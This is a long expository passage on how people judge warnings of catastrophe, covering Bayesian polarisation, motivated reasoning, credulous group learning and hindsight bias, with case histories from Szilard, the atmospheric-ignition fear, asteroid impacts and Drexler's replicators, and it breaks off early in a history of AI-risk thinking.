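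Even when polarisation occurs, it need not be a mistake, as the earlier case of two jurors who trusted different sources showed. Jern and colleagues describe background beliefs that could have had the same effect in the death-penalty study. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. An opponent is 80% sure that it does not deter crime, and also thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with him. Both assume that when the experts are right, 90% of studies reach the correct answer. They also assume that when the experts are wrong, the experts' bias makes a study equally likely to come out either way.

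Under these assumptions, two studies will contradict each other 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. A contradiction is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, and each student thinks that if the experts are wrong, her own side is right. For the supporter, the probability of a contradiction is 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 44%, if the death penalty works, and 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 24%, if it does not. The contradiction has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favour of her belief, so she should move from 80% to 88%. By the same reasoning, the opponent should move from 20% to 12%.

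A small group that thinks the experts are mistaken could also use this argument. If the field produces mixed results, the group can say it would expect that from researchers working with a false theory. The argument is valid if research becomes less reliable when the consensus is wrong. An outsider can investigate whether it does, for example by finding out how much studies in the field disagreed before earlier changes of consensus.

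Jern and colleagues do not claim that the students reasoned like this, only that the results can't rule it out. Supporters who had first read the favourable study became slightly more convinced after they read the unfavourable one, whereas this reasoning should have made them less convinced. That looks more like bias, but the original paper did not report how much individual answers varied, so the change may have been noise.

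In an experiment by Scott Plous (1991), supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was not. Successful containment is reassuring to someone who expects breakdowns in any complex plant, but the same event is alarming to someone who thinks a safe plant wouldn't have such breakdowns. A near miss can therefore make two reasonable people disagree more, and neither the people who expect disaster nor their critics can tell from the other side's reaction alone that it is biased.

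### Polarisation without strong feelings

To test whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a question that nobody was likely to care about. A patient had one of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was, and participants said which class they thought the disease belonged to and how sure they were. They then saw two contradictory test results.

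In one condition, one result pointed to the most common disease on the chart and the other to a very rare disease from the opposite class. The second result was probably an error, so participants should have become more certain of their first answer. In another condition, the results pointed to a rarer disease from the favoured class and a more common one from the opposite class, so participants should have become less certain. In a control condition, the results cancelled out.

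Some participants also had to say which of the two tests was more likely to be accurate. Among them, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% in the control condition, and 63% became less certain when they should have, compared with 39% in the control condition. Participants who did not have to choose between the tests showed the same tendencies, but when they should have become more certain, they most often became less certain.

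Many people got the answer wrong, but their errors did not all favour what they already believed. The chart and the test results made some people more confident in their first opinion and others less confident, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Polarisation can evidently occur without any wish to be right about politics or religion, though the experiment doesn't rule out that such wishes play a part when people do care.

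### Why motivated reasoning is hard to identify

Suppose an opponent of nuclear power becomes more worried after a contained breakdown. A critic may say that she believes what suits her, but she would have reacted the same way if she had always thought that a safe plant wouldn't have such breakdowns. To tell which explanation is right, the critic needs to know her priors about everything that affects what the breakdown means, and he usually knows only what she thinks of nuclear power.

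The same freedom to choose background assumptions helps people who want to excuse bias, because they can invent one that makes almost any reaction reasonable. People can easily move from "this could have been reasonable" to "this was reasonable", but the mathematics doesn't support that step. A person's wishes may also have affected the background assumption. Someone who trusts a newspaper because he likes its conclusions can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to every article and still be reasoning from his wishes.

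Some reactions to evidence are unreasonable whatever one's priors. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, whether the ball lands on red, black or green. Before a spin, a person's probability that the wheel favours red must equal the average of the probabilities she could have afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, so if one result would raise it, another must lower it.

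This suggests testing people by asking how each possible outcome would change their beliefs. Suppose the opponent of nuclear power is 60% sure that a plant is unsafe and thinks there is a 25% chance of a contained breakdown this year. If a breakdown would raise her confidence to 70%, a year without one must lower it to about 57%. Someone who would grow more worried either way is not responding to evidence. The questioner has to ask her before the year begins, because afterwards she can adjust her account of what she expected. The same question would reveal the same mistake in a critic who takes breakdowns as proof that safety systems work and quiet years as proof that there was never any danger.

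Experimenters can also remove the influence of priors. Agranov and Detkova credit Michael Thaler (2024) with a design that separates motivated reasoning from sound updating. Thaler asked people about politically charged quantities and had them give a figure such that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be higher or lower. They then received a message, from a source that might or might not be truthful, saying either that the answer was higher than their figure or that it was lower. Because they considered the two equally likely, neither message gave them more reason to trust the source than the other. People nevertheless trusted the message more when it suited their politics.

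This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, even if the death-penalty study isn't. It is harder to apply to an outlier group, because people in a dispute about catastrophe can have motives for believing either side. Believing in a danger might give someone a sense of purpose, and disbelieving in it might let someone else keep working without worry. The worried and sceptical participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project barely changed their views, but this doesn't show which group, if either, had such motives.

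### Counting the same evidence more than once

Group discussion introduces other errors. In an experiment in Colorado, about 60 people met in small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from Boulder, a liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from Colorado Springs, a conservative city, became more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with each other.

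Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, show that a group can rationally reach a more extreme belief than any of its members held before they talked. Suppose five engineers each start by giving a dam a 1% chance of failing, and each runs an independent test that yields a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of failure. Alone, each would reach only 2.9%. If they share their results, the combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243, and they should all move to 71%.

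But if the five engineers have all read the same report and have run no tests of their own, the ratio is still 3, and they should stay at 2.9%. Glaeser and Sunstein think people often fail to make this distinction. Their model describes "Credulous Bayesians", who combine opinions correctly except that they overestimate how independent the opinions are. A thoroughly credulous group would end at 71% in either case.

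They prove that as credulity increases, a group's beliefs become more extreme and less accurate, and its members underestimate their error by more. Under some conditions, adding people makes the group worse. In an extreme case, everyone in a group estimating a quantity relies on one source and treats every other person's opinion as independent. Someone who ignored the source and guessed the average value would have an average squared error of 0.25, while the source's error has a variance of 1.

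| People in the group | Average squared error the group expects | Actual average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

One person who uses the source sensibly does a little better than someone who ignores it. Three credulous people do slightly worse, and ten do much worse while believing they are nearly three times as accurate as one person. This happens only if the shared error is large and people greatly underestimate how much they share. Otherwise, larger groups usually do better.

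As evidence that people really are credulous, Glaeser and Sunstein argue that the Colorado participants could hardly have learned much from their neighbours, because they had heard the arguments about affirmative action and civil unions for years. This is plausible, but it is inferred from how familiar the topics were, and participants may still have learned something from finding out that others agreed with them. This objection applies less to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. He asked people to match lines of obviously different lengths after several of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. At least 70% of participants went along with a wrong answer at least once in twelve trials. Some of them probably wanted to avoid standing out, so the result reflects conformity as well as credulity.

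Credulity makes members of a small group who read the same few authors more likely to accept the outlier view, and makes everyone else more likely to dismiss it, because the majority's opinions also have common sources and are more numerous. In both cases the remedy is to count only the people who examined the matter for themselves. Glaeser and Sunstein add that credulous people gain more than careful ones from joining a group whose members rely on different sources, because the credulous would not otherwise correct for the errors they share.

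### When the firmest believers shape what others learn

People also learn from each other in chains, as when a newcomer learns from someone who joined last year and later teaches the next newcomer. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated these chains. Each person combined a prior with examples from the previous person, then produced examples for the next. If everyone has the same prior and reads the examples correctly, the chain settles on that prior. If people have different priors, the chain need not settle on their average.

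In one simulation, 95% of people had no preference for or against a rule of grammar, and 5% had an extremely strong prior in favour of it. On average, the population expected about 52% of sentences to follow the rule, but when the language was passed along a chain of these people, almost 80% did. The uncommitted people adjusted to whatever they heard, including from the committed people, who hardly adjusted. When the simulated learners always acted on the most probable theory, instead of sometimes acting on less probable ones, nearly everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth person in the chain.

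In another simulation, 12 jurors voted in turn, each seeing the previous juror's vote. Independent jurors ignored that vote and had a 40% chance of voting for the plaintiff. Followers began 60% in favour of the plaintiff but treated the previous vote as 90% reliable, so a vote for the plaintiff raised them to 93% and a vote for the defendant lowered them to 14%. All the jurors had watched the same trial, so the previous vote contained no new evidence. In a jury of followers, the chance of a vote for the plaintiff rose from 60% to about 67%, and the jurors usually all voted the same way. When half the jurors were independent, that chance settled between 40% and 45%, close to the independent jurors' 40%.

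Navarro and colleagues then asked Australians and Americans questions about Australian politics and gave them another person's recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. They built chains from the answers. As in the simulations, people with stronger priors had more influence on the result, and the result did not match the average opinion of the two nationalities.

A community's shared belief may reflect what its firmest members thought at the start, even if most current believers had no strong opinion when they arrived. This effect is separate from that of who chooses to join. An outsider who counts a hundred believers may be seeing a view that came from the priors of five people, and if she is credulous she will accept it too readily. A profession's scepticism can likewise come from a few people who were certain that a danger was absurd.

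The effect has limits. When equally firm believers held views at opposite ends of the range, they roughly cancelled out and the average hardly moved. People in the chains also learned only from the previous person, while real newcomers can read the original arguments and look at the world. Earlier work by Perfors and Navarro found that a chain follows the facts more closely when learners also get evidence from outside it. An outsider can ask whether a group's newcomers go back to the evidence or learn mainly from older members.

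### Judging catastrophes

People who have assessed a group fairly still have to assess the danger it warns of. Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) applied the psychology of judgement to events that could kill most or all of humanity. Most of the biases below can work for or against his side, which matters because he had warned of such dangers for years and could be suspected of choosing biases that favour it.

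Scope neglect is a failure to care much more about a larger harm than a smaller one. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Those who read that 2,000 birds were at risk offered $80 on average, compared with $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. The economist Richard Carson reviewed many later surveys in 1997 and found that most did detect a higher payment for a larger benefit, though payments usually rise much less than in proportion. This bias pushes listeners towards dismissing an outlier group's priorities, though it doesn't affect how probable a danger seems. A listener who feels much the same about a million deaths and eight billion will think the group is exaggerating.

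A different bias comes from judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In 1973 they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often third, but words that begin with R are easier to think of, and 105 people said that most of the letters were more common in first place. Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters and did not find the pattern that availability predicts, so this famous demonstration is weak.

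The availability heuristic has more support from studies of actual dangers. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2005 that people's estimates of such risks fitted the number of cases they could recall among people they knew. Nobody can recall a human extinction, which makes people more likely to dismiss warnings of one. Films about the end of the world may have the opposite effect by supplying fictional examples.

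Adding detail to a scenario can also make it seem more probable. A combination of events can't be more probable than any one of them, but people often judge it to be, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate probabilities for the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and others the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although their scenario was a special case of the first group's.

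Researchers have reproduced the conjunction fallacy many times. It becomes less common, but doesn't always disappear, when they ask participants how many cases out of 100 would fit each description. Group discussion doesn't reliably reduce it. Glaeser and Sunstein cite a finding that groups make fewer conjunction errors than individuals when individuals seldom make them, but more when individuals often do.

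A vivid, detailed story of a catastrophe may therefore persuade people more than it should. Yudkowsky also noted the opposite mistake of underestimating the chance that at least one of many things will happen. If a disaster could happen through ten independent routes, each with a probability of 3%, its overall probability is 26%. Someone who examines the routes one at a time and finds each unlikely may wrongly dismiss the whole danger.

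Hindsight bias affects how people judge warnings after the outcome is known. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. He told some students that one of the four had happened and told others nothing about the outcome. All then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the background. Each of the four endings seemed more likely to students who had been told it happened. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 participants and found the effect again.

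After a disaster, the people who warned of it seem to have had plain evidence, and their critics seem foolish. If nothing happens, the same warning looks sillier than it was. Knowing about this hindsight bias may not help much. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge for floods. Of those told only what the city knew when it decided, 24% said yes. Of those also told that a flood had followed, 57% said yes, and so did 56% of those who were told about the flood and warned about hindsight. Someone who wants to judge an old warning fairly should begin with what its supporters and critics wrote before they knew the outcome.

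## Historical warnings of catastrophe and what moved their critics

Four warnings from the twentieth century are documented well enough to judge in this way. Between 1933 and 1939 a physicist warned that atomic bombs were possible, and in 1942 another asked whether such a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. In the 1980s scientists warned about asteroids, and an engineer warned about microscopic machines that could copy themselves. In each case we can ask what those who gave the warning knew that others didn't, what fears or reading had already influenced them, and what changed their critics' minds.

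### Szilard and the chain reaction

Scientists argued about atomic energy for decades before anyone could release it. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) collected these scientists' statements in *Nuclear Fission* and found eminent people on both sides. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". In 1936 the physicist Niels Bohr thought that the more physicists learned, the more remote useful atomic energy looked. The believers knew that atoms held enormous energy but had no way of getting it out.

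Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had a good reason for doubt. Researchers at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts. But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that people who expected to use atomic energy were talking "moonshine". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited the claim to the means and knowledge then available.

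Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Nazi Germany, read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled thinking, as he crossed a street, that some element might absorb one neutron and release two. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If each new neutron split another nucleus, the number of splits would double at every step. Eighty doublings would give about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculations were right, but they covered only reactions that needed a new projectile each time, not a chain reaction that produced its own.

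Szilard had therefore found a new consideration. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934, which is some evidence that it didn't depend on Szilard's personality. But Szilard didn't know of an element that would work. He suspected beryllium, because the published masses implied that its nucleus could break apart, but the published mass of helium was wrong. He couldn't raise the £2,000 he wanted to have someone test all 92 elements. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes Szilard as little known among nuclear physicists, which probably made it harder for him to get support.

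Most physicists had never heard the argument, so their disbelief did not come from evaluating it. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that described the chain reaction, and then asked the British government to keep it secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. In January of that year, Rutherford said in a public lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them with little energy. A chain reaction would have met that condition.

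Szilard kept looking for a suitable element. In 1938 he found that indium, another candidate, was stable, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. This letter is the best evidence that his belief depended on the facts, since someone who was merely attached to the idea would have kept the patent. A few weeks later he learned that the chemist Otto Hahn had discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits in two after absorbing a neutron. Szilard immediately realized that the fragments should release more neutrons, and he cabled the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

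The discovery of fission also changed other people's minds. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. After the news spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. Nobody had to persuade them, because they drew the same conclusion as Szilard once they learned the fact they had been missing.

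Not all the physicists thought a chain reaction was likely. When Szilard sent word that the matter should be kept secret, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, by which he meant 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a dramatic possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could therefore have disagreed about secrecy even if both had put the chance at 10%.

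Fermi's 10% estimate was reasonable, because nobody had yet measured whether fission releases neutrons, and Szilard had given up only weeks before. In March 1939 Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, and he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi also found them, with a different experiment. Governments took longer to persuade. Ord says the American programme sped up largely because of British calculations and the physicist Mark Oliphant, who flew to the United States to ask why nobody had acted on them.

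Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, in 1932. Anderson, a physicist who worked with Szilard and Fermi, offered this as the simple, though incomplete, explanation of what had prepared Szilard to invent the chain reaction. But Szilard wrote that although the book impressed him, he took it as fiction, and it didn't start him wondering whether such things could happen. He did say that he wanted the patent kept secret because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean. By his account, Wells shaped his view of the consequences but did little to convince him that the physics would work.

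Szilard's temperament mattered as well. He said that experts who declared things impossible had always irritated him. In Berlin he had kept two suitcases packed, and he took a train to Vienna the day before the Nazis began stopping passengers at the border. A man like this was more likely than most to look for a flaw in Rutherford's argument and keep looking for five years without support. But his temperament can't explain why Fermi's apparatus also detected neutrons. Szilard was recalling these events in about 1960, long after Hiroshima, so the dated patent and letters are better evidence than his story about the street.

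Katja Grace investigated the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings and says that Szilard's predictions were better than his plans. He correctly predicted bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But it is unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and Grace judged that it did neither.

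### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer and a few colleagues met at Berkeley to discuss whether the heat of an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked whether it could also ignite the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, spreading the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

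This fear had a long history. In 1903 Rutherford had joked that a suitable detonator might turn the whole globe into helium. But Teller was asking about a specific reaction, and his question followed from the group's belief at the time that deuterium might be easy to ignite. They later found that it was very difficult. Timidity also seems unlikely to explain his question, since he went on to help create the hydrogen bomb.

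Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated how often nitrogen nuclei would react. In an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely" and thought that this quickly convinced both Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller, who had raised the alarm, was among the first to drop it, because a colleague had produced a calculation that he could check.

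Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail. He, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known paper on it in August 1946, a year after the first atomic test. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that it isn't clear whether the physicists had relied on exactly the same reasoning before the test.

The 1946 argument compares how fast a region of hot air gains and loses energy. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei react and loses it when electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by treating every close collision between nitrogen nuclei as a reaction, but the losses were still greater at every temperature. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*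 quotes the one feature they found disquieting, that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures. But reaching those temperatures would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was planning, and in so large a volume of hot air the electrons would lose energy in a second way, which the 1.6 ratio leaves out.

Bethe (1946) also gave the public an argument based on stars. The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million. Even at that heat, one of the most likely reactions takes several million years to use up its fuel. Stars also contain plenty of the elements found in air and water, which would already have burned if they burned easily. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of temperatures inside stars depend partly on theory.

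Rutherford had once reassured a friend about atomic energy by similarly arguing that if such a disaster were feasible, it would have happened long ago on this ancient planet. This argument works only if conditions at least as extreme have already occurred in nature. It works for the atmosphere because stars are hotter than the air around a bomb, but it is much weaker for a lump of purified uranium, which had never occurred naturally.

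Compton seems to have stayed worried, and Bethe thought this was because Compton had never seen the calculations. After the writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959, the test became associated with a chance of catastrophe of about three in a million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* accepts that Konopinski and his colleagues fairly definitively refuted the danger, but points out that they didn't give a probability or any basis for deriving one.

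The three physicists conceded a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called for more work. Ord is uneasy about how they reached their answer, because wartime secrecy prevented outside review and they had a strong motive to find the bomb safe. He compares their work to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Since those designers made their mistake after much longer study, Ord doubts that the chance of a serious error in 1942 was below 1%.

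This criticism of the procedure is fair, but it has less force against the conclusion, because Bethe described margins of many powers of ten and an error by a factor of three would barely reduce them. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood returned to the question in 1979 and ruled out a spreading explosion in the air or the oceans. Wellerstein reports their estimate that igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium as the sea contains. Teller's worry was mistaken, but he was right to raise it, because everyone's lives were at stake and settling the question took only some work by a few physicists.

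### Asteroids

In 1956 the zoologist M. W. de Laubenfels suggested that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. He had little evidence, and few scientists took much notice. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel made a similar claim in the journal *Science*, and within a few years scientists in several fields were arguing about it.

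The difference was a measurement. The Alvarez group wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay in Italy, formed at about the time the dinosaurs died out, had taken to build up. They planned to estimate this from its iridium, a metal that is rare in the earth's crust but falls steadily from space in cosmic dust. They found about 30 times the background level, far too much to have come from the usual fall of dust, and similar peaks in Denmark and New Zealand. They considered an exploding star, but the clay lacked a form of plutonium that such an explosion should have left. They concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck the earth and thrown up enough dust to block out the sun. An earlier fear of asteroids can't easily explain their conclusion, because they had set out to measure how long the clay took to form.

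Many palaeontologists replied that the dinosaurs had declined gradually, and some geologists blamed huge volcanic eruptions in India. Critics could also point out that no one had found the crater. In 1984 researchers reported quartz grains marked by a violent shock, and in 1991 a group of geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico, about 180 kilometres wide, as the probable impact site. Most specialists came to accept the impact, though some still think the eruptions contributed to the extinction.

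Astronomers such as Eugene Shoemaker had to count craters and asteroids to estimate how much danger people face from impacts this century, because one impact 66 million years ago couldn't show that. In 1992 a group working for NASA proposed a systematic search and called it the Spaceguard Survey, after a warning system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. The case for the search rested on the counts, though fiction again helped people to picture the danger. In 1994 a broken-up comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. This got politicians' attention, although specialists already knew that such collisions happened. Part of its effect probably came from the availability heuristic.

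People who took the danger of an asteroid strike seriously did more than their critics to show that it was small for now. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and it reached that goal by about 2011. None of those found is known to be on course to hit the earth in the next hundred years. If an asteroid that size strikes about every 500,000 years, the average chance is 1 in 5,000 per century. Ruling out 90% of them reduces the chance for the next century to about 1 in 50,000.

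### Drexler's replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted machines the size of large molecules that would build things almost atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each replicator took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler calculated that the copies would outweigh the earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw material. He warned that tough, fast-spreading replicators might escape and consume living things, a danger that became known as grey goo.

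Drexler had no evidence equivalent to the iridium. He reasoned that living cells already contain molecular machines that can copy the whole cell, and that nothing in physics seemed to prevent engineers from designing hardier ones. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman had suggested building things atom by atom, and Drexler had worked on plans for space settlements as a student, so he was used to taking ambitious engineering seriously when it existed only on paper. An outsider in 1986 could agree with every observation he cited and still reject the conclusion, because accepting it depended so much on trusting a long chain of reasoning.

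In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley disputed an early step in Drexler's argument. He argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle individual atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that enzymes assemble molecules without fingers, and the two still disagreed at the end of a published exchange in 2003. Robert Freitas, who agreed with Drexler that such machines were possible, had examined a later step in 2000. He calculated that replicators consuming living matter quickly would give off enough heat to be detected.

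Further thought about design changed Drexler's own position. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need replicators that roam freely and feed on whatever they find. A factory of machines fixed in place, which depended on people for materials and instructions, would be simpler and more efficient, and it couldn't replicate out of control. Somebody could still build a runaway replicator on purpose, but that would be difficult, and one was unlikely to arise by accident. They were more concerned about new weapons.

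Drexler had therefore dropped his assumption that useful replicators would also be dangerous, but he didn't accept Smalley's claim that replicators were impossible. Nobody has built one, so that dispute remains open. Drexler's willingness to revise the warning is some evidence that he reached it by reasoning, though it also shows how easily a careful person can overlook a weak step in his own argument.

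### Why remembered cases mislead

People defending an outlier view often cite the first of these stories. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it in an argument about advanced AI. One of its morals is that first intuitions, even those of a renowned expert such as Fermi, are often a poor guide to drastic change.

But Fermi dismissed both nuclear dangers. He said "Nuts!" to the chain reaction in 1939, and before the test in 1945 he jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. He was wrong about the chain reaction but right about the atmosphere. Bethe was also right about the atmosphere, and according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute". Someone who knew only the story of 1942 could conclude the opposite,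 that experts' first reactions to alarming ideas are reliable.

Correct warnings are easier to remember because the event keeps them famous. Suppose small groups issued 200 warnings of catastrophe over a century and 10 were right. If people remember 8 of the 10 correct warnings and 10 of the 190 false ones, then 8 of the 18 remembered warnings, or 44%, came true, although the real share was 5%. In this example, people are about 15 times as likely to remember a correct warning as a false one. An outsider who knew the actual ratio could correct for this bias, but nobody has measured it.

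Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning may later look like a false alarm. And no historian will record a correct prediction of human extinction. A commenter on Wellerstein's post made the related point that the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only people on surviving planets can observe it.

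Szilard's case still shows that a little-known person can be right when the leading expert is wrong, and Teller's shows that a brilliant physicist can raise a false alarm about the end of the world. In the first three cases, most people changed their minds when they got a new observation or a calculation they could check. But these cases are famous partly because they were resolved, and history books are less likely to include a dispute that no measurement could settle.

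### What a fair sample would need

Even with a complete list of past warnings, someone would still have to decide which ones resemble the warning at hand. The same reference-class problem arises when choosing a starting probability for a new danger. Szilard's warning could count as a physicist's prediction about physics, a warning of a new weapon or a warning about the survival of civilisation, and each class has a different record. One warning can also contain several claims. Drexler predicted that replicators were possible, which remains undecided, and that they might escape by accident, which he later thought unlikely, so a critic could count him as wrong while a supporter left him off the list.

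AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) is one attempt to define the class in advance. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for efforts against a new kind of danger that leading scientists weren't very worried about. The prediction had to be complicated, and the response had to begin at least 15 years before the expected event, be useful for little else, and offer few chances to learn from mistakes. The project found four reasonable examples, three of them Szilard's actions on nuclear weapons and the fourth Wells's novel. All four concern the same danger, so they count as one case when estimating how often such warnings are right. AI Impacts also wanted to know whether successful efforts of this kind are rare because few people try or because most fail, but four examples are too few to tell.

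To get a fair sample, researchers would have to select warnings before looking up their outcomes. They might take every prediction of a worldwide disaster in certain journals and newspapers between 1900 and 1980, including forgotten ones. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as an outlier view, how long to wait and what would make a prediction correct. To avoid hindsight bias, other people who don't know the outcomes would then rate the evidence for each warning. Finding such raters would be hard for warnings about atomic bombs but easy for an obscure scare from 1925. The researchers would also have to collect dismissals, since how often sceptics were wrong means little without knowing how often they were right.

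Badash and colleagues came close to this for one subject. Their history includes hopes that failed, such as a chemist's suggestion in 1900 that disks of radium might light bicycle lamps. It also includes critics with odd starting assumptions of their own. The physicist Robert Millikan was convinced that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork", so people could never do the earth any enormous damage. But the historians chose the subject because fission was eventually discovered, and they probably would not have been interested in forty years of argument about an energy source that never arrived.

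In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and judged that only four were in fact false alarms. This suggests that people are too quick to call a warning false. It doesn't show how often warnings are right, because Hansen and Tickner counted a warning as a false alarm only if it had led to regulation that later proved unnecessary, and they set aside warnings that governments had ignored. Nobody appears to have compiled a comparable list for warnings of human extinction, which would require searching old journals for forgotten predictions.

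## How the community worried about AI risk formed

Nobody yet knows whether the warning about advanced AI was right, so we can't use the outcome to judge whether the people who gave it had noticed something others had missed. But they left a long written record, and we can often work out from it what they had read, which way they leaned beforehand and what they said had changed their minds.

### Two Victorians who didn't believe it

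In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler suggested that machines were evolving too, and much faster than animals. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a writer argues that machines will supplant the human race.

In a letter to Charles Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Butler called his own theory "obviously absurd" and said he had worked it out "for mere fun". He wanted to show how easily someone with a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. Critics had accused him of mocking evolution, so he had some reason to tell Darwin this even if it wasn't true. If he meant it, he was the first person to publish the argument at length, and he offered it as an example of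 why people shouldn't trust clever arguments.

George Eliot took up the same theme in 1879, in a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. Her narrator, Theophrastus, has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He imagines that later machines will reason, repair themselves and reproduce, and that natural selection then "must drive men altogether out of the field". His friend Trost objects that machines depend on people to build them, feed them and interpret their results. Theophrastus answers that better machines need less tending, so they may eventually need none.

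Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the chapter as a parody of debates about the future, in which neither man reasons well. Theophrastus jumps from a machine that weighs coins to one that finds true premises, and Trost is just as carried away by his hopes. Small also traces the chapter's title to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871). Eliot evidently knew the idea was in circulation, because Theophrastus describes his premises as "flying about in the air with other germs" and says "Nobody really holds them."

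### Turing, Wiener and Good

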